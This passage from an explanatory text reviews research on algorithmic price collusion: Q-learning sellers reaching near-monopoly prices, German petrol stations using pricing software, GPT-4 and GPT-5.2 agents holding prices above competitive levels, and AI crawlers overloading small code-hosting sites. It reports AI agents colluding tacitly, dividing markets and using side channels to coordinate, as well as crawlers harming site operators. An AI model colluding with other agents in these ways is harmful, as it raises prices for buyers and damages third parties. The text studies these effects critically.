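For the sellers this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with greed of 3 and fear of 10, in which cooperating means charging the high price. The table leaves out the buyers because they are not players. When both firms raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.92, total sales fall from 94 units to 73. The firms gain about 23 between them, while the buyers lose about 39 in consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to them and what they pay. The agents' collective return would include only the firms' gain.

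### Q-learners that learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learners in this market. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. They could not communicate, and they knew nothing about demand at the start. Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

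profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0 per cent at the competitive price and 100 per cent at the monopoly price. The average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent for every one of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 runs of each. In the main setting it was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

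High prices can also come from poor learning. In Waltman and Kaymak's simulation of competing firms, the Q-learners restricted output most when they had no memory and ignored the future, although such learners cannot punish a rival and have no reason to fear punishment. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested what kept their algorithms' prices high. Once the strategies had settled, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period to the level that maximised its immediate profit, then let both sellers follow their learned strategies again.

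When one seller was forced to cut its price, the other retaliated. From a shared price of 1.78, for example, the other seller cut its price to about 1.54, and the two usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. The seller forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases. Cooperation also mostly disappeared when punishment could not work. The profit gain fell to 16 per cent with a discount factor of 0.35, and it was small for sellers without memory.

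These sellers are selfish independent learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so they add to the evidence from matrix games that such learners need not defect. But learning took about 850,000 periods on average in a typical setting, or several years even if prices changed every few minutes. A company could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but what the algorithm learns is specific to the rival it trained against. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new rivals, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent before recovering.

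Faster algorithms weaken this objection. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a newer learning method that can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods.

### Whether punishment keeps the prices high

The forced price cut tests only one way of undercutting a rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) confirms that a one-period cut is unprofitable for 92 per cent of pairs, but it also reports that playing the best possible strategy against each seller's final, frozen strategy raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. On this account, the sellers keep prices high because they never try the better strategy.

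This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results. Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best reply to each rival's final strategy, and their sellers fell short of it by only 0.2 per cent on average in the main setting and no more than 1.2 per cent in any other. The two studies may have trained their sellers or measured the gain differently. Until someone explains the gap, it is unclear how far punishment sustains these prices.

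Frick's results fall in between. Punishment made one-period price cuts unprofitable in 36 per cent of his simulations. In the rest, cuts were profitable, but typically by only a few hundredths of a per cent. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can keep prices above the competitive level for ever without punishment.

Buyers pay the same either way, but the explanation matters for claims about what selfish learners do. Untaught agents in Cleanup looked like free-riders because they had never learned to clean. Conversely, a seller that has never found a profitable way to undercut its rival looks cooperative, but it might start to defect if it learned better.

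It is also unclear whether companies use such algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most of this research relies on Q-learning, which nobody has shown to be common in real pricing. It also cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

### German petrol stations

The main field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, compared stations that adopted it with stations that did not. The stations did not announce their choice, so the researchers had to infer it from price records. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four authors, describe the method in a summary with the same title. The team looked for abrupt changes in four habits:

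- how many times a day a station changed its price;
- how fast it reacted to rivals' prices;
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how it responded to local weather.

A station counted as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these habits came within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

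Stations that choose to adopt the software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for all its stations. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent, and by much more where a station had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent when all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did.

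In an earlier draft by Assad and co-authors, margins in markets with exactly two stations did not change when one station adopted pricing software, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. This is the most informative result in the study because one would expect a lone adopter to gain as well if the software only predicted demand better.

In markets where every station adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, but a hand-written rule to match any lower price would also produce it. Brown and MacKay show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that simple rules for reacting to rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium, so higher margins do not prove that the algorithms learned to collude.

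The price records also do not show which software each station used. Harrington (2024) names one supplier, a2i Systems, as widely used in Germany. If two neighbouring stations bought the same product, the supplier could in principle coordinate their prices, acting as one decision-maker in place of two independent learners. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they could not tell which algorithm each competitor had adopted and knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any supplier or brand. The method also assumes that brands changed nothing else that affected margins when they adopted the software.

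### Language models as sellers

A company can use a language model to set prices without long training on prices first. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the market described above for 300 periods. Each copy received the last 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The prompt made long-run profit the top priority. It did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a machine.

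Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. In the first, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and in the second they pointed out that pricing below the competitor typically leads to more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. The two agents earned close to monopoly profits with the first, and their profit gain with the second was about 55 per cent on Calvano and colleagues' scale. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the average profits amount to a gain of about 43 per cent on the same scale.

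When the two firms used different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. Choosing a prompt can therefore become a dilemma of its own, because two firms do better if both use the other prompt.

The agents' notes sometimes included warnings against starting a price war. To check whether such warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. The price rose by about 0.04 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but the two sentences had opposite effects, so their content evidently mattered.

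There is less evidence that the agents punished each other effectively. With the first prompt, an agent's price fell by about 0.01 on average after its competitor's had fallen by 0.1, and the reaction then faded over several periods. Under the demand formula, a seller that dropped its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one period would gain about 7 and lose only about 3 from a reaction of that size, so retaliation this mild would not deter a seller that weighed the gain against the loss. Large cuts might provoke a stronger reaction than the small changes that dominate this average, but unlike Calvano and colleagues, Fish and colleagues did not force one agent to make a large cut.

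Later work suggests that the high prices are easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical, patient agents kept prices high, but differences between the agents weakened the effect. Instructing the agents to avoid collusion pushed prices below the competitive equilibrium, to between 1.03 and 1.05, which is close to cost. A seller would give up nearly all its margin by following this instruction, so few companies would add it voluntarily.

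Sellers can cooperate in other ways. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models divided the market between them when they chose how much of several goods to supply. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

All of these markets were simulations. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing, but this does not show how such agents behave toward one another. Measurements from marketplaces where agents trade with each other for real customers would be much more useful.

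### Crawlers on small code-hosting sites

Web crawlers are a possible example of defection outside the laboratory. In 2025, operators of small code-hosting sites complained that crawlers collecting material for AI companies were overloading their servers. This resembles a commons dilemma, because each crawler gains by downloading more pages while all visitors share the server's limited capacity.

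Overloading a website is a social dilemma among web crawlers only if all their owners would be better off with restraint. That could be true if overloading makes the site fail or leads its operator to block every crawler. But a company that has already copied the site loses little when it goes down, and most of the harm falls on the operator and human visitors. The crawlers would then be harming outsiders without defecting on one another.

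The operators' statements are good evidence that their servers were under strain, but much weaker evidence about the crawlers' incentives, which the operators could not observe, or about how the crawlers came to behave as they did. Engineers can set a crawler's request rate directly, so a crawler can overload a site without learning anything from reward.

Restraint among crawlers would help the sites and their visitors, and possibly the crawlers' owners too, but when sellers hold back from undercutting each other, their customers are worse off. Judging whether cooperation between agents is desirable therefore requires measuring its effects on others as well as on the agents.

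### Why field cases seldom settle the question

We can count a deployed system as evidence about reward-maximising learners only if we know what each agent earns by cooperating and by defecting. Calvano and colleagues could calculate these payoffs for every pair of prices. The petrol study measured margins, which are not the same as payoffs because a station with a higher margin may sell less fuel. The crawler complaints include no payoffs for the crawlers.

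The learning rule is usually secret as well. According to Clark and Ershov, suppliers of pricing software advertise machine learning and say that most customers let the software run without intervention, but reveal little about how it works. When the software cuts a price after a rival's cut, a researcher therefore cannot tell whether it learned to retaliate or was programmed to respond that way.

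People also make many of the decisions. *Learning to Charge More* describes a US case in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement, so the software cooperated only because its owners had already decided to.

Access to the software would remove some of these obstacles. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities and courts could demand a company's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulation of its industry. Investigators could then force a price cut and watch the response, which they cannot do with human managers.
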